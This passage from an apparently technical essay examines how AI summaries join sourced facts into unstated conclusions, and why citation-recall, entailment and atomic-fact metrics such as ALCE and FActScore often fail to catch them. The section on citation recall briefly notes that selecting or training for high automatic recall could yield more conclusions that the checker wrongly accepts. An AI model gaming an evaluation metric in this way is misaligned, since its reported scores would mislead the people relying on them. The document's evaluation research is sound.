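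The rates in the table therefore probably greatly overestimate how often a model adds a conclusion that an editor would remove. They also exclude conclusions drawn by combining findings from different papers, because each summary covered only one. The researchers didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified, but that doesn't matter here, because a conclusion can be true even if the paper doesn't state it.

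### Added opinion in news answers

The journalists in the EBU study found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. That figure includes outdated facts, missing context and missing references. The category closest to unstated conclusions is "editorialization", which means adding words that imply a point of view or value judgment not found in the cited source. The journalists found 141 significant cases of it, which is the 6% in the table. Gemini had the highest rate, at 11%.

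This category includes closing verdicts like the one on Trump's tariffs but leaves out many other unstated conclusions, because journalists marked only opinions that readers might attribute to the journalists' own organisation. They counted false causes and overly broad claims under accuracy, where 20% of answers had a significant problem. They rated accuracy as a whole, so the 20% includes both Copilot's claim about Musk's resignation and answers that named the wrong pope.

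The category also includes faults that aren't unstated conclusions. For example, ChatGPT cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF when it said that Trump had often used "simplistic, even flawed" methods to set tariffs. RTBF hadn't used either word. ChatGPT added its own judgment, but loaded adjectives don't necessarily come from combining facts.

The rate of editorialization varied from 2% to 15% between broadcasters. Deciding whether a phrase implies a point of view takes judgment, and the EBU says that differences in how journalists applied the scale probably contributed to this variation, although it tried to make the ratings consistent.

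There are signs of improvement. The EBU compared 362 answers from a similar BBC test in December 2024 with 237 from 2025. The share with a significant problem in separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. Editorialization also fell, and the answers seemed to contain fewer opinionated conclusions. However, three of the four assistants were paid versions in the first round, while all four were free in the second.

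Better models may have changed these rates again. Jordaan (2026) reports in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that chatbots can get facts right while failing on context and judgment, and can subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. But a failure of context may be an omission rather than an added conclusion.

None of the studies in the table measured how often a model joins sourced facts into a conclusion that no source states, so none of their percentages is a rate for unstated conclusions. Wiki Education's figures on failed verification don't measure this either. The studies also don't give separate rates for false causes, merged people or closing verdicts, and they tested models that are now well behind the best available.

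### Causes that researchers have tested

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. But randomness alone can't explain why the changes went mostly in one direction. With a plain prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 medical abstracts that had no broad conclusion, but narrowed only 3 of the 20 that had one.

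They also tested the wording of the request. Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary, though the effect varied by model. DeepSeek's rate on the medical abstracts rose from 29% to 67%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 14% to 8%. Telling a model to work step by step made no significant difference overall.

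The researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make a model more likely to produce them, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. Their experiment shows that the instruction can backfire, but they say this explanation still needs to be tested.

### Causes that remain conjecture

Many people ask for "key takeaways" or "implications" when they want a summary, and this wording probably affects what they get. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test such a prompt, and the EBU study offers only indirect evidence. In that study, 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which calls for a judgment, had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. But the rate was 47% for answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, so questions that don't call for judgment can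 also produce many flawed answers.

The journalists' prompts, which began with instructions such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", may have contributed to false attributions. Gemini may have complied by writing "according to CBC News" without finding a CBC source. The EBU suggests this explanation but says it can't be sure. Asking the same questions without the instruction would be a simple test.

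Another possible cause is training text. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing argues that models tend to produce statements that are common in their training material, so they replace a specific fact about an inventor with general praise. Scientists often generalise, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may have learned the habit from them. Both ideas are plausible, but neither source tested them. Training text also can't easily explain why Claude's summaries stayed close to the originals while LLaMA's didn't, since developers presumably train their models on similar published science.

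The difference might come from how developers refine models after that. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains it to produce more of what they like. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to cautious ones. They see some support for this in ChatGPT-4.5, which was still a research preview when they tested it and had a rate of only 26% on the medical abstracts. But the two Claude models were finished products, and their rates were lower, at 14% and 22%.

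Expert raters may not reward unstated conclusions either. The Wikipedia editors who reviewed STORM liked its breadth, but some marked it down for connections they couldn't verify. Raters who don't check the sources might not notice such connections, or might even take them for insight. Researchers could test this by showing people two versions of a summary, one with an added conclusion and one without, and asking which they prefer before and after reading the sources.

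STORM's results also suggest that more source material can lead to more improper connections. The full system collected about 100 different sources per article, compared with about 40 when the researchers removed its simulated interviews between a writer and an expert. Forty sources can form 780 pairs, while 100 can form 4,950, so the opportunities to connect unrelated facts grow much faster than the number of sources. STORM uses only some of its sources in each section, which reduces the number of pairs it can combine. Shao and colleagues compared the quality of the two versions' outlines, but not the number of improper links in the finished articles.

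## Checking each sentence against the sources it cites

Shao and colleagues counted the unsupported sentences in STORM's articles by having a small model compare each sentence with the sources it cites. Researchers often score model-written text this way. The method could also catch conclusions that no source states, depending on how much the model doing the checking may infer and whether it reads the cited sources together or one at a time.

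### How human raters do it

Rashkin and colleagues' standard, "Attributable to Identified Sources", relies on human raters who work in two stages. A rater first reads the machine's text without its source and says whether all of it is understandable. If it is, the rater then sees the source and says whether it fully supports everything in the text. The researchers hide the source at first because raters who can see it may use it to fill gaps in an unclear sentence. Five people rate each text, and the majority decides.

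In the second stage, raters apply the "according to" test, and a single unsupported detail fails the text. If the source says that New York's subway opened in 1904, an answer of "late 1904" fails. Misleading wording and missing context also count as failures. The instructions suggest that raters ask whether the source would agree with the interpretation, a question from the ethics handbook of the US broadcaster NPR. This question comes close to Wikipedia's ban on synthesis, because writers are unlikely to accept a conclusion they never drew.

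The standard allows some inference. A system may cite several passages that together justify a statement through "certain forms of multi-hop reasoning", which means combining facts from different places. The examples given are simple calculations that Wikipedia also allows.

For summaries, the raters judged the whole text at once. Rashkin and colleagues chose this because two passages can each be faithful but together convey something different, for instance if the summary changes the order of events. Implied conclusions arise in much the same way, so judging the whole text has an advantage over checking each sentence separately. But every text in their experiments had only one source document or table, so the raters never had to judge a conclusion that combined two documents.

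Pairs of raters agreed 89% of the time on whether the source supported a summary. On a sample of 50 summaries, individual raters agreed 86% of the time with two experts, who tended to be stricter. Even after practice, a rater needed more than four minutes per summary, which is a good reason to automate the job.

### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the raters with an entailment model, a program that checks whether one text follows from another. In its benchmark, ALCE, a system answers questions from 100-word passages, with up to three citations per sentence.

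The entailment model, TRUE, has 11 billion parameters and was trained on six collections of labelled text pairs, some made for fact-checking. It takes a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. The output is usually written φ(premise, hypothesis).

For a sentence s with a set of citations C, citation recall is:

> recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(all passages in C, s) = 1
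>
> recall(s) = 0 otherwise

The software joins the cited passages and gives them to the model as one premise, so it tests whether the passages together support the sentence. The recall of a whole answer is the average over its sentences. This average can hide a serious fault, because a 50-sentence report with one unsupported conclusion still has a recall of 98%.

Citation precision looks for citations that contribute nothing. A citation c is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

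> (a) φ(c, s) = 0, so c doesn't support the sentence alone
>
> (b) φ(C without c, s) = 1, so the other citations support the sentence without c

A citation scores 1 if the sentence's recall is 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Precision is the average score over all citations.

The formula goes wrong when a source supports only part of a sentence. Suppose a sentence gives the year builders finished Aldmere's Eastgate library and the month it closed. It cites a local history, which gives both dates, and a council report, which gives only the closing date. The report can't support the sentence alone, and the history can support it without the report, so ALCE counts the report as irrelevant and precision is 50%. Most editors would be glad to have the second reference. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and *ALiiCE* (2024), which proposes a finer-grained way to score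 citations, works through a similar case from a real dataset.

ALCE agreed with human judgments 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The agreement was weaker when the researchers used the score to choose between answers. They had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, this raised automatic recall from 75.3% to 83.9%, but recall as judged by people rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%, a little over half as much. The gap was smaller on a set of "how" and "why" questions. Training a system to score well on recall could produce more of the conclusions that the entailment model wrongly accepts.

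### Scoring a fact and a conclusion

A small example shows what these formulas do with an unstated conclusion. Here are two sources about Eastgate:

> Source A, a local history: Builders finished the Eastgate library in 1936.
>
> Source B, the council report: The council closed the Eastgate library in March 2023.

A harmless "A and B" sentence is "Builders finished the Eastgate library in 1936, and the council closed it in March 2023." An "A and B, therefore C" sentence is "Builders finished the Eastgate library in 1936 and the council closed it in March 2023, so it had lent books for 87 years." Both sentences cite the same two sources, but neither gives the date when lending began.

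Neither source alone supports either sentence, because each gives only one of the dates, but together they support the harmless one. Whether they entail the other sentence depends on the entailment model. Many readers would assume that a new library soon began lending, and a model's result might well reflect the same assumption, so the table gives both possibilities. The table also includes a test of single-source support, in which a sentence passes only if one of its citations supports all of it, and a citation counts only if it supports the whole sentence by itself.

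| Test | "A and B": recall | "A and B": precision | "A and B, therefore C": recall | "A and B, therefore C": precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint support, if the model infers C | 1 | 2/2 | 1 | 2/2 |
| Joint support, if the model doesn't infer C | 1 | 2/2 | 0 | 0/2 |
| Single-source support | 0 | 0/2 | 0 | 0/2 |

The harmless sentence gets full precision under joint support because it needs both citations. Source A doesn't mention the closure and source B doesn't give the year 1936, so each citation meets condition (a) but not condition (b). If the model infers C, the sentence with the conclusion also gets full precision, by the same calculation. If it doesn't, that sentence's recall is 0 and both citations automatically score 0, although each supports part of the sentence.

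A test of whether the cited sources together support a sentence can therefore give the conclusion the same perfect scores as the harmless sentence. A test of whether any single source supports the whole sentence rejects the conclusion, but only because it rejects every sentence that needs two sources, including those Wikipedia allows.

Many summary sentences combine information from several source sentences. In *Where did you get that?*, B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) had three analysts judge how well passages from news articles supported 30 sentences from human-written summaries. Support appeared better when software supplied three source sentences than when it supplied one with its neighbours for context. The researchers had expected that some summary sentences would fuse several source sentences. The experiment was small, and some of the extra sentences were about another time or only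 a related topic, but the result suggests that checking each summary sentence against only one source sentence would reject a lot of sound text.

Using both tests would at least identify the sentences that pass only when the sources are read together. Someone would still have to separate the harmless ones from those that draw a conclusion none of the sources states.

### Looser rules for longer text

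ALCE's rules suit short answers with a citation after every sentence, but longer reports often cite a source once and then discuss it for several sentences. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) relaxed the rules for systems that write a research paper's "related work" section, which describes earlier studies.

In their version of citation precision, a citation counts if it supports at least one claim in its sentence. This solves the problem of partial support, so the council report would no longer lose its point for containing only the closure. However, precision then doesn't measure whether a conclusion is sound. In the sentence about 87 years of lending, source A supports the first claim and source B supports the second, so precision is 2/2 even if the model rejects the conclusion, C.

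The benchmark replaces recall with claim coverage. A sentence scores 1 if its sources support all of its claims, and sources cited in neighbouring sentences may count too. Suppose a report says that builders finished Eastgate in 1936, citing A, and that the council closed it in 2023, citing B. A third sentence, without a citation, says, "Eastgate had therefore lent books for 87 years." ALCE would give this sentence a recall of 0 because it has no citation. With a window of two sentences on each side, claim coverage would use A and B, and the sentence would score 1 if the model inferred the conclusion from them. ALCE is no better at detecting the conclusion, because its model could make the same inference if the third sentence cited both sources.

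Patel and colleagues also count the description of the new paper, usually its abstract, as a source for every sentence. This could matter for a typical conclusion in such sections, that no earlier study has done what the new paper does. That claim is unlikely to appear in any of the earlier studies, but if it appears in the abstract, the sentence can pass the check based only on the word of the researchers whose paper it promotes.

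*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) also takes more than the cited passages into account. Its annotators first decide whether each sentence came from the user's question, the retrieved passages, earlier sentences in the answer, or the model's own knowledge. They then rate the citations from 1 to 5, but only for sentences that draw on the retrieved passages.

Under the guidelines, information counts as the model's own knowledge only if it can't be found in the other material or "reasonably inferred from" it. An annotator who thinks 87 years of lending can reasonably be inferred from the two dates therefore has no reason to mark it as unsupported. The guidelines don't define "reasonably", so a stricter annotator could disagree.

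Xu and colleagues exclude from the score any sentence that follows only from earlier sentences in the answer, so a conclusion in its own sentence may get no rating. One of their examples begins "Therefore" and gives the calories in an Oreo without its filling. Another concludes that it isn't possible for some planets to orbit the Sun in the opposite direction. Wikipedia would probably allow the first as a routine calculation but would require a source for the second.

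Excluding these sentences makes sense for rating citations, because no retrieved passage contains the reasoning. But it also leaves out many of the sentences a checker should examine for unstated conclusions, including verdicts at the end of an answer. The excluded category made up 9.3% of the sentences in the dataset, although it also includes statements such as "I cannot find an answer".

The automatic version of CiteEval had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings of individual sentences, compared with 0.41 for recall calculated as in ALCE. But the raters were following CiteEval's own guidelines, so the result shows that a model can apply those guidelines fairly well, not that the method is better at finding conclusions that no source states.

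### What a reader infers and what a source states

Entailment depends on what a reader would infer, so an entailment model's output of 1 is correct when A and B make C very likely. But a Wikipedia editor would still have to find a source for C.

Research on attribution generally treats a failure to infer as a mistake. *AttributionBench* (2024) examined 321 wrong judgments by GPT-3.5. In 39% of the cases where the model rejected a claim that the evidence supported, it had failed to make a necessary inference or to summarise the evidence. The paper recommends building models that reason better over evidence. Such models would make fewer mistakes by the benchmark's standard, but they could also accept more of the conclusions that Wikipedia forbids.

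*Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) makes inference part of what counts as support. It describes four ways in which citations can support an answer:

- **Single:** one citation supports the answer.
- **Union:** several citations each supply an independent fact, as in the harmless sentence about Eastgate.
- **Intersection:** several citations supply facts about the same person or thing.
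- **Concatenation:** the facts form a chain, as when one source says that Ann is taller than Ben and another that Ben is taller than Cal.

A checker applying Wikipedia's rule would accept a union but look closely at a chain, because the chain's conclusion may be new. *SAFE* (2025), a system that attributes sentences to sources while a model is writing, labels each sentence as needing no reference, one or several. It puts unions, intersections and chains together in the last group, so a checker could use the label to find sentences that need a test of joint support, but not to identify which of them draw a conclusion.

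Conclusions that depend on a single word are even harder to catch. Rashkin and colleagues define a sentence's meaning in context as its "truth-conditional meaning", which leaves out the contrast implied by "but". If a writer cites good sources for both facts about the United Nations, the version with "but" and the version with "only" should both get a recall of 1. A human rater could still object that the wording is misleading, but TRUE receives only the premise and the hypothesis, with no instruction to look for misleading wording.

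These measures also penalise text that Wikipedia permits. "The capital of France is Paris" gets a recall of 0 if it has no citation, as does a well-documented fact with the wrong reference. A low recall score is therefore a reason to look for a source, but it isn't evidence of synthesis.

### How accurate the verifiers are

Summaries by current models still need checking. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard by the company Vectara for summaries of supplied documents. Its figures for October 2026 put hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% for the latest models of four developers, namely Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Like the earlier counts of unsupported text, these rates don't separate unstated conclusions from other faults.

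The usual way to compare verifiers, the programs that check claims against sources, is a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. It appeared in 2024 along with MiniCheck, a small verifier that could match GPT-4 on this task. The test set has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, each with a source text and a human label. Verifiers get a score for balanced accuracy, which *ThinknCheck* (2026) defines as:

> balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

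A verifier that guessed at random would score about 50%.

| Verifier | Balanced accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | *ThinknCheck* |
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4% | *ThinknCheck* |
| ThinknCheck-1B | 78.1% | *ThinknCheck* |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.45% | Hobbs and Hinson |
| GauntletScore | 79.51% | Hobbs and Hinson |

The best verifiers as of November 2026 are only about two percentage points ahead of MiniCheck-7B. GauntletScore, which combines the answers of three models, is effectively level with nimble-v4-max, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%.

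The averages combine datasets with very different scores. On WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims and the sources they cite, nimble-v4-max scored 87.1% and GauntletScore 81.9%. On ExpertQA, which pairs experts' questions with sourced answers, every leading system scored about 60%.

Averaging the two kinds of accuracy also hides which mistakes a verifier makes. Two of the models inside GauntletScore, used alone, accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught about 67% of unsupported ones. In a report with 1,000 sentences, 20 of them unsupported, a verifier with these rates would catch about 13 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 108 supported ones, so about one flag in nine would be correct.

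Some of the measured error may come from the labels. *AtomCite* (2026), which tests whether cited pages support claims, found that noisy automatic labels could change measured accuracy enough to reverse the ranking of systems. LLM-AggreFact uses human labels instead, but people also disagree. B and colleagues asked three analysts to mark source passages that contradicted a summary sentence. In one set of comparisons, one analyst marked 12, another marked 2 and the third marked none.

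For unstated conclusions, the most useful figure would be accuracy on claims that need several sources. The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard breaks results down only by dataset, so it doesn't include that figure. Hobbs and Hinson also switched off the parts of their system that weigh several sources and check causal claims, because the benchmark allows a verifier to use only the text it supplies. Their score is therefore little evidence of how the full system would handle a claim that one event in Aldmere caused another.

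Another recent verifier has a similar gap. *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that compares a claim with one source document and names the type of error it finds. Its six types include invented material, swapped names and "scope inflation", which would fit a medical finding that a summary has broadened, but none covers joining accurate facts into a new claim. On the ClearFacts benchmark, Yuan and colleagues report F1 scores, which balance missed errors against false alarms, of 69.0 for their model, 81.2 for MiniCheck and about 84 for ClearCheck-8B, the best verifier they list. They don't break these scores down by number of sources either.

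*Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* labels its test cases by how the evidence combines, so researchers can use it to measure accuracy on claims with several sources. It also cites an earlier finding that AutoIS, then the most common automatic evaluator, often made mistakes on such claims. But the benchmark counts a claim as supported if it follows from a chain of facts. A verifier that scored perfectly on it would recognise when a conclusion follows from several sources, and would pass that conclusion even if no source stated it.

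### Which unstated conclusions fail the test

A test of joint support can catch a conclusion that doesn't follow even from all the sources combined. For example, an accurate verifier would output 0 for "The library closures set back children's reading in Aldmere". STORM's claim about religion in Lahaina failed the automatic check that Shao and colleagues used.

The test is less reliable when the missing step seems natural. One summary in the study by B and colleagues said that a widow had known an alleged gunman for almost 10 years. The source said she had been married to him for almost 10 years, so she had presumably known him for longer. The analysts noticed the discrepancy, but the two statements are similar enough that a verifier could easily accept the source as support for the summary.

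People also tend to assume, without noticing, that two mentions refer to the same person. In the question-answering tests by Rashkin and colleagues, most disagreements between raters and experts about whether a source supported an answer involved cases where the two named someone differently. For example, the raters accepted an answer about a charity founded by John Mayer, but the experts rejected it because the source mostly called him "mayer". The raters were probably right about the musician, but it would be a mistake to make the same assumption about the two Aldmere records that mention a J. Marsh. If a verifier reads both records as one premise and assumes that they are about the same person, it will pass the sentence that merges them.

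A conclusion is also more likely to pass when the evidence for it is better. For example, the conclusion about Aldmere might pass if reading results there had fallen only near the closed branches. So the measure is most likely to miss the conclusions that readers would find most convincing.

When a verifier rejects a sentence, the sentence gets a recall of 0 whether the fault is a fabricated fact, a wrong citation or an unstated conclusion. SEVA's output is more helpful because it pairs phrases in the claim with phrases in the source and marks each one as a match, a mismatch or not found. In the sentence about Eastgate, both dates should match, and "had lent books for 87 years" should be marked as not found.

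## Checking facts one at a time, and what splitting loses

A verdict on a whole sentence doesn't show which part lacks support, so many researchers split a text into smaller statements and check each one separately. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind. It is good at finding invented details, but splitting a text discards whatever its wording adds to the separate facts, which often includes an unstated conclusion.

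### How FActScore works

The method begins by having a language model split a text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. A person or another model then compares each fact with a trusted source, such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that the source supports:

> FActScore(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every atomic fact a in A

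Here y is the text, A is the list of its atomic facts, |A| is the number of facts in the list, and C is the trusted source. The bracketed term is 1 if C supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. To score a language model, researchers average this figure over all the requests the model answered.

Splitting makes sense because a sentence can be partly right. In ChatGPT's biographies, sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Citation recall would give such a sentence 0, the same score as one that was entirely wrong.

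Min and colleagues asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check every fact against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. This checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a model whether each fact is true. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. But these scores are averages, in which wrongly accepted facts can cancel out wrongly rejected ones. The researchers warn that individual judgments are less reliable, which matters to someone checking a single summary.

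FActScore can catch a conclusion stated in its own clause. "The library closures set back children's reading in Aldmere" is one statement, and a careful checker would find no support for it. The annotators rejected a similar judgment from PerplexityAI, that an actor's achievements would "surely prove to be as heroic" as those of his characters. Wikipedia contains those words, but only as a quotation from a journalist. However, a single fault in a long text barely lowers the score, as with average citation recall.

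### Scoring the United Nations pair

Wikipedia's two sentences about the United Nations give the same pair of atomic facts:

1. The UN's stated aim is to maintain international peace and security.
2. There have been 160 wars since the UN's creation.

Suppose that reliable sources support both.

| Sentence | Supported facts | FActScore | What the wording implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… but since its creation there have been 160 wars" | 2 of 2 | 100% | The UN has failed |
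| "… and since its creation there have been only 160 wars" | 2 of 2 | 100% | The UN has done rather well |

The word "but" joins the two facts, so it disappears when the model separates them. "Only" is part of the second fact and might survive, giving "There have been only 160 wars since the UN's creation." That wouldn't change the score, because a checker would probably read "only 160" as "160 and no more", which the source supports, without checking the suggestion that 160 is a small number.

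A better checking model wouldn't help, because the right answer for each fact is "supported". The score is correct for the two facts, but it doesn't measure how the sentence combines them.

Min and colleagues didn't design the method for sentences like these. They assume that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source's contents don't conflict or overlap. They chose biographies partly because these mostly satisfy the assumptions, and they warn that FActScore may not suit human-written text with "intentional or implicit deception". *OpenFActScore* (2025), which describes an open-source version, repeats the three assumptions. A high score on a text about a disputed subject is therefore weak evidence that the text is faithful.

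### What connecting words add

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "p but q" is true under the same conditions as "p and q", although the two differ in meaning. A splitter that has to preserve only what makes a sentence true can therefore replace "but" with a full stop.

"Therefore" is more controversial. The philosopher Paul Grice, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature*, did not want to call a sentence like "Jill is English and therefore brave" "strictly speaking, false" if the second part didn't follow from the first. Kent Bach disagrees, arguing, according to the same encyclopedia, that the sentence says more than that Jill is English and brave. A splitter could drop "therefore" as safely as "but" on Grice's view, while on Bach's it would have to keep a third claim, that Jill's being English makes her brave or is a reason to think so.

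Bach's view is the better guide for checking summaries. A writer who puts "therefore" between two facts presents the second as following from the first, and a reader is entitled to ask for the source of that inference.

The word "because" affects whether a sentence is true. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give the example that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both halves are true, but the causal link is absurd. If the splitter keeps only the halves, the sentence gets a FActScore of 100%. That is a splitting mistake, since the sentence plainly makes the causal claim that was dropped. Chiang and Lee note that neither their own metric nor earlier ones check for this.

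Some recent systems still encourage this kind of split. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a claim splitter with a rule that treats joined clauses and adverbial clauses, which include most "because" clauses, as signs that a claim isn't yet atomic. In its worked example, a sentence says that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and won the physics Nobel in 1921. The system splits the sentence at "and", then replaces "He" in the second claim with Einstein's name. Both claims are true, but some readers of the original sentence will suppose that Einstein won the prize for relativity, when the Nobel committee singled out his work on the photoelectric effect. Someone who saw only the two separate claims would have no reason to check this.

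### True facts about different people

Chiang and Lee tested what happens when the facts in a biography belong to several people with the same name. They collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 people. For each name, they gave a language model five short passages from Wikipedia and asked it to write a biography using only those passages, with citations.

Llama-2-13b-chat wrote a paragraph saying that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer, and the death year is that of another Dick Hanley, known for American football. Wikipedia supports each fact, so the paragraph's FActScore is 100%, but the person it describes never existed. The researchers point out that citation recall has the same weakness, so a biography like this can also score perfectly on that measure.

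Their alternative, D-FActScore, puts facts into one group if a reader with no other knowledge would take them to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches the group and counts a fact as supported only if that page supports it. In one biography of the explorer John Hemming, the model added a school and a physics degree that belonged to two other men of that name. The biography's FActScore was 100% and its D-FActScore was 71%.

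Three annotators scored 100 paragraphs from each of three models. The last two columns of the table are averages per paragraph.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would think it describes | People it really describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama beat Tulu on FActScore because it often copied sentences from the passages, which makes each fact likely to be supported. But it came last on D-FActScore because it was worse at telling the people apart. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

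The gaps show that FActScore can miss a fault affecting many of the facts in a text. They don't show how often current models merge people in ordinary summaries, because the models tested were from 2023 and the researchers chose the names to provoke this error. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did, but scored them about 4 to 8 points higher.

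The method also depends on a source that already separates people who share a name, as Wikipedia does by giving each Dick Hanley his own page. Aldmere's council minutes and a court report aren't sorted this way, so a checker would have to work out whether they refer to the same J. Marsh before D-FActScore could help. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that this would be harder with sources from the open web.

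### True events in a false order

Readers also draw conclusions from the order in which a text presents events. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of a couple, Mike and Amy. Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, and Amy seems partly to blame.

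The researchers built a benchmark of such stories, called MontageLie after the film technique of giving scenes a new meaning by rearranging them. They began with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into a list of events in chronological order, and software shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new story from the shuffled list, adding one event at a time, and was told to present each event as happening after everything already in the text.

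They controlled the difficulty by counting how many pairs of events were in the wrong order:

> shuffle degree = pairs in the wrong order ÷ all pairs
>
> all pairs = n(n − 1) / 2, for n events

The easiest false stories had a shuffle degree of 80% to 90%, and the hardest had 5% to 15%. A story with ten events has 45 pairs of events, so at the hardest level three to six pairs would be in the wrong order. Annotators read a sample of 200 false stories and judged that nearly all kept the original events intact but changed the meaning.

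The researchers then tested whether evaluation methods scored the correct summaries higher than the false ones. They used AUC-ROC, which is roughly the percentage of comparisons in which the correct summary gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50.

| Method | Average | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 50.5 | 49.7 |
| AlignScore, which checks each sentence | 56.6 | 56.3 |
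| GPT-4o-mini, judging the whole text | 64.2 | 58.6 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 57.9 |

FActScore did no better than guessing because splitting the text removed the evidence its model needed. The same model did noticeably better when it judged the whole text. Newer models would presumably judge whole texts better still, but FActScore would continue to do no better than guessing, because even a perfect checker would approve every event in both versions.

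DoveScore is the repair that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", for which order doesn't matter. It checks both kinds against the source, then arranges the correct events in the order that the source gives and in the order that the summary gives, and compares the two:

> DoveScore = α × (share of events supported) × (1 − shuffle degree) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptive facts supported)

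The weight α is the proportion of the text's facts that are events. DoveScore was almost 15 points better than FActScore, but only one point better than asking GPT-4o-mini about the whole text, and slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini at the hardest level. DoveScore's sorting step has to recover the order of events from sources that average about 4,200 words, and the researchers think this step needs the most work.

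MontageLie tests a narrower problem than unstated conclusions. Each false story contradicts its source about when things happened, so a checker can find the fault by comparing dates or scenes. The Aldmere sentence correctly puts the library closures before the fall in reading results, and nothing in the sources contradicts it. A perfect score on MontageLie would therefore not show whether a method could catch what the Aldmere sentence implies.

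### Sentences copied from the source

Even a summary made entirely of copied sentences can mislead. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, studied systems that summarise an article by copying sentences or parts of sentences from it in their original order. They ran 16 systems on 100 news articles and had annotators examine all 1,600 summaries.

One article began by reporting that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest. The next two sentences began "But they do leave their trash" and "That's why an experienced climbing group from the Indian army plans to trek up". A summarization system selected the first and third sentences but omitted the one about trash, so its summary gave the climbers' failure as the reason for the expedition.

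The annotators found at least one problem in 484 summaries, or 30.3%. Most of these left a reference or connection unclear rather than creating a false one. In 15.4% of all summaries, it was unclear what a word such as "he" or "that" referred to, and in 10.7% the sentence that a connecting word such as "but" depended on was missing. In 3.9%, a word such as "he" or "that" referred to the wrong thing, as in the Everest summary. A connecting word or fragment created a false link in only 1.1%. Another 4.9% were misleading in some other way, for example because the selection was biased.

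The 1.1% figure probably leaves out many implied connections, because the annotators marked only links that had a connecting word. The researchers thought links without one were rare in their data and would cause too much disagreement. Their results for misleading summaries suggest they were right about the disagreement. At least one of two annotators called 149 summaries misleading, but both did so for only 79, even after seeing each other's answers.

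Automatic measures did badly. FactCC, which checks each sentence against the source, and DAE, which checks each grammatical link, had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.05 with the total number of problem types that people found. The researchers' own measure, ExtEval, reached 0.54, mainly by detecting dangling pronouns and connecting words. But its best component for misleading summaries, which compares the summary's emotional tone with the article's, had a correlation of only 0.14 with people's judgments of whether a summary was misleading.

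### Testing the repairs

D-FActScore and DoveScore each restore one kind of information that splitting removes. Other repairs change the splitting itself.

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that fully atomic facts are too small. They want each fact to carry just enough context to make sense alone. The added context can expose a summary that has treated two people as one. "J. Marsh was fined for fraud" matches the court report, but "J. Marsh, who chaired Aldmere's library committee, was fined for fraud" doesn't, because the report doesn't mention a committee. *DnDScore* (2024) presents a prompt that splits a text and adds context in one step.

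*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a model list the relationships in a sentence, such as cause, time order and contrast, before splitting it. This gives the model a chance to make "X happened because Y" a separate claim. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (2025) also uses relations between clauses to check summaries of long documents. It reports that sentences with several clauses are more likely to contain errors, which is a reason to check the links between clauses in long sentences first.

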